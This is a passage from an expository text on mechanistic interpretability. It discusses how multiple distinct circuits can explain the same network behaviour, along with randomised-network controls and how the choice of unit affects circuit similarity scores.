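Even with fixed prompts and no sampling error, the tests may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al.) examines this in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It is trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

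They first ran every subnetwork alone and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its location in the network. One can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, and not both are", or as "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". The researchers took two such algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps, requiring an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found perfect placements for both algorithms, 159 in total, not counting any that only narrowed another.

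As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and under 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

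Some of this excess comes from a lenient test. A circuit had to work by itself, but the network did not have to fail without it. The test also allowed circuits that contain a smaller perfect one. However, there were still many placements, even though these had to meet a stricter causal standard. Preferring the smallest circuit did not settle the question either, and it is hard to justify rejecting a quite different explanation because it has one more neuron.

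Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the model's edges to get one indirect object circuit, $R$, and then trained another mask with a penalty for using the same edges,

$$\frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$. With every other edge set to zero, both circuits chose the right name on every prompt. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, of which they shared only 96, for a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. Chance would give about 46 shared edges. By repeating the process, Chen and colleagues found 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them shrank with each addition.

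They distinguish this from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation, and conclude that the circuits coexist in the normal model. But their figures leave room for doubt, because without the first circuit, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still had all but 96 of the second circuit's edges. Either both circuits depend on the edges they share, or the second works only when most other edges are switched off. In the latter case, the weights would make the second circuit's computation possible, but the intact model may never perform it.

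One of the circuits that Chen and colleagues found has just three edges, and they could still find another good circuit after removing any one of them. The route from the input through a duplicate token head, an inhibition head and a name mover to the output takes four edges, so the small circuit must choose the name in some other way. It can still count as accurate, because accuracy here requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one, not that the circuit match the model's logit difference or make the same mistakes.

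### Testing the method on a randomised network

Some methods return an explanation even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The paper does the equivalent for language models by analysing BERT with random weights. Several of the model's activation patterns correlate with whether a film review is positive, and a simple classifier predicts this from its activations better than chance.

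Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the correlations, but a classifier's better-than-chance accuracy on random activations can be real, since the activations still depend on the words in the review. The proposed control is to run the same method on networks with the same architecture and random weights, and check whether the trained network's result stands out. If 30 of 100 random networks produce a circuit that scores at least as well, the score is little evidence that training created the circuit.

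Randomising the whole model is the simplest version of this control. Reinitialising only one layer tests whether a finding depends on what that layer learned. A partly trained copy of the model can show whether the structure appeared before the model could do the task. The random copy of an MLP layer in the dispute over subspace patching was a control of this kind, as were the random models in which nonlinear maps found a position variable.

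A circuit can pass this control without being unique, since two circuits with almost no edges in common could both score far above anything in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the control a low bar for this reason, and attributes the remaining ambiguity to two causes with different remedies. The data may be too weak to rule out many of the possible explanations, in which case restricting what counts as an explanation helps. The network may also have several routes that are each sufficient, and then only more targeted interventions can show what each one does.

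### Whether this is a problem

One reply is that several descriptions can all be correct. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with forces or with energies and get identical predictions. Descriptions at different levels of detail are also compatible, such as an account of the indirect object task in terms of heads and one in terms of the signals between them.

This defence applies only to circuits that predict the same result for every experiment, and Chen and colleagues' two circuits don't. If the model uses the first circuit, cutting that circuit's edges should remove the behaviour and cutting the second circuit's edges should not. But cutting either circuit's edges reduced accuracy to below 50%, so neither circuit alone predicts both results, and the two can't simply be different descriptions of one mechanism.

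Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, which would require either a causal reason for leaving a part out or an explanation that accounts for every state of the network. Such rules would exclude many of the 85 XOR circuits. Requiring necessity alone would not settle which of Chen and colleagues' circuits to choose, since both passed that test. Setting the removed edges to values from contrast prompts instead of zeros would be a useful next step, because it would keep the rest of the model closer to its normal state. Some networks may also have two sufficient routes, in which case a rule that always selects one would give an incomplete answer.

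The third reply is to stop looking for a single true circuit and aim only for prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* develops this view by treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network. Researchers state in advance which questions they want to answer with it, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. A circuit used to predict answers to ordinary prompts then has to meet a different standard from one used to predict the effects of an edit.

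This makes non-uniqueness less worrying but doesn't remove it. Explanations that fit the tested prompts equally well can lead to different predictions for new prompts, and anyone relying on a circuit has to know which predictions are right. The pragmatic view is most convincing when researchers test the candidate circuits on the cases where those predictions differ. Makou and colleagues did this for word frequency using transfer tests, and found that the differences between circuits had almost no practical effect.

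### How the unit changes the count

Two circuits that are identical when compared by component can be nearly unrelated when compared by subspace. Suppose a model uses the same ten edges on two prompts, and each edge carries one singular direction. If the direction matches on only two of the edges, the circuits have a similarity of 1 as sets of edges. As sets of edge-direction pairs, they share 2 of 18 distinct pairs, a similarity of 0.11. The multilingual results are similar, with common heads and many separate signals.

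Searches over finer units also have more possible circuits to choose from. In GPT-2 small, there are about 64 times as many pairs of an edge and a singular direction as there are edges. The singular directions come from a fixed list, but a method that can choose any direction has infinitely many candidates, and several nearly parallel ones may work equally well. For such methods, it makes more sense to compare the subspaces that two searches find, or the effects of intervening on them, than to count exact matches.

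Circuits can look more alike than they are when they are made of coarser units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits of heads and MLP layers with circuits of single neurons, for six tasks in five models. The coarser circuits were highly consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance about as much as ablating the task's own. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but far less consistent. Some of the consistency of coarse circuits may therefore come from components that many tasks need.

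When researchers test a circuit with every outgoing edge of its components left intact, they include connections that the search rejected. Two circuits with different edges can therefore be almost identical when run. Using a coarser unit can have the same effect.

Any similarity score therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs with the same units. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency bands had a Jaccard similarity of 0.37, but circuits from repeated runs on a single band had a similarity of only 0.39, so the low score across bands is not strong evidence of separate mechanisms.
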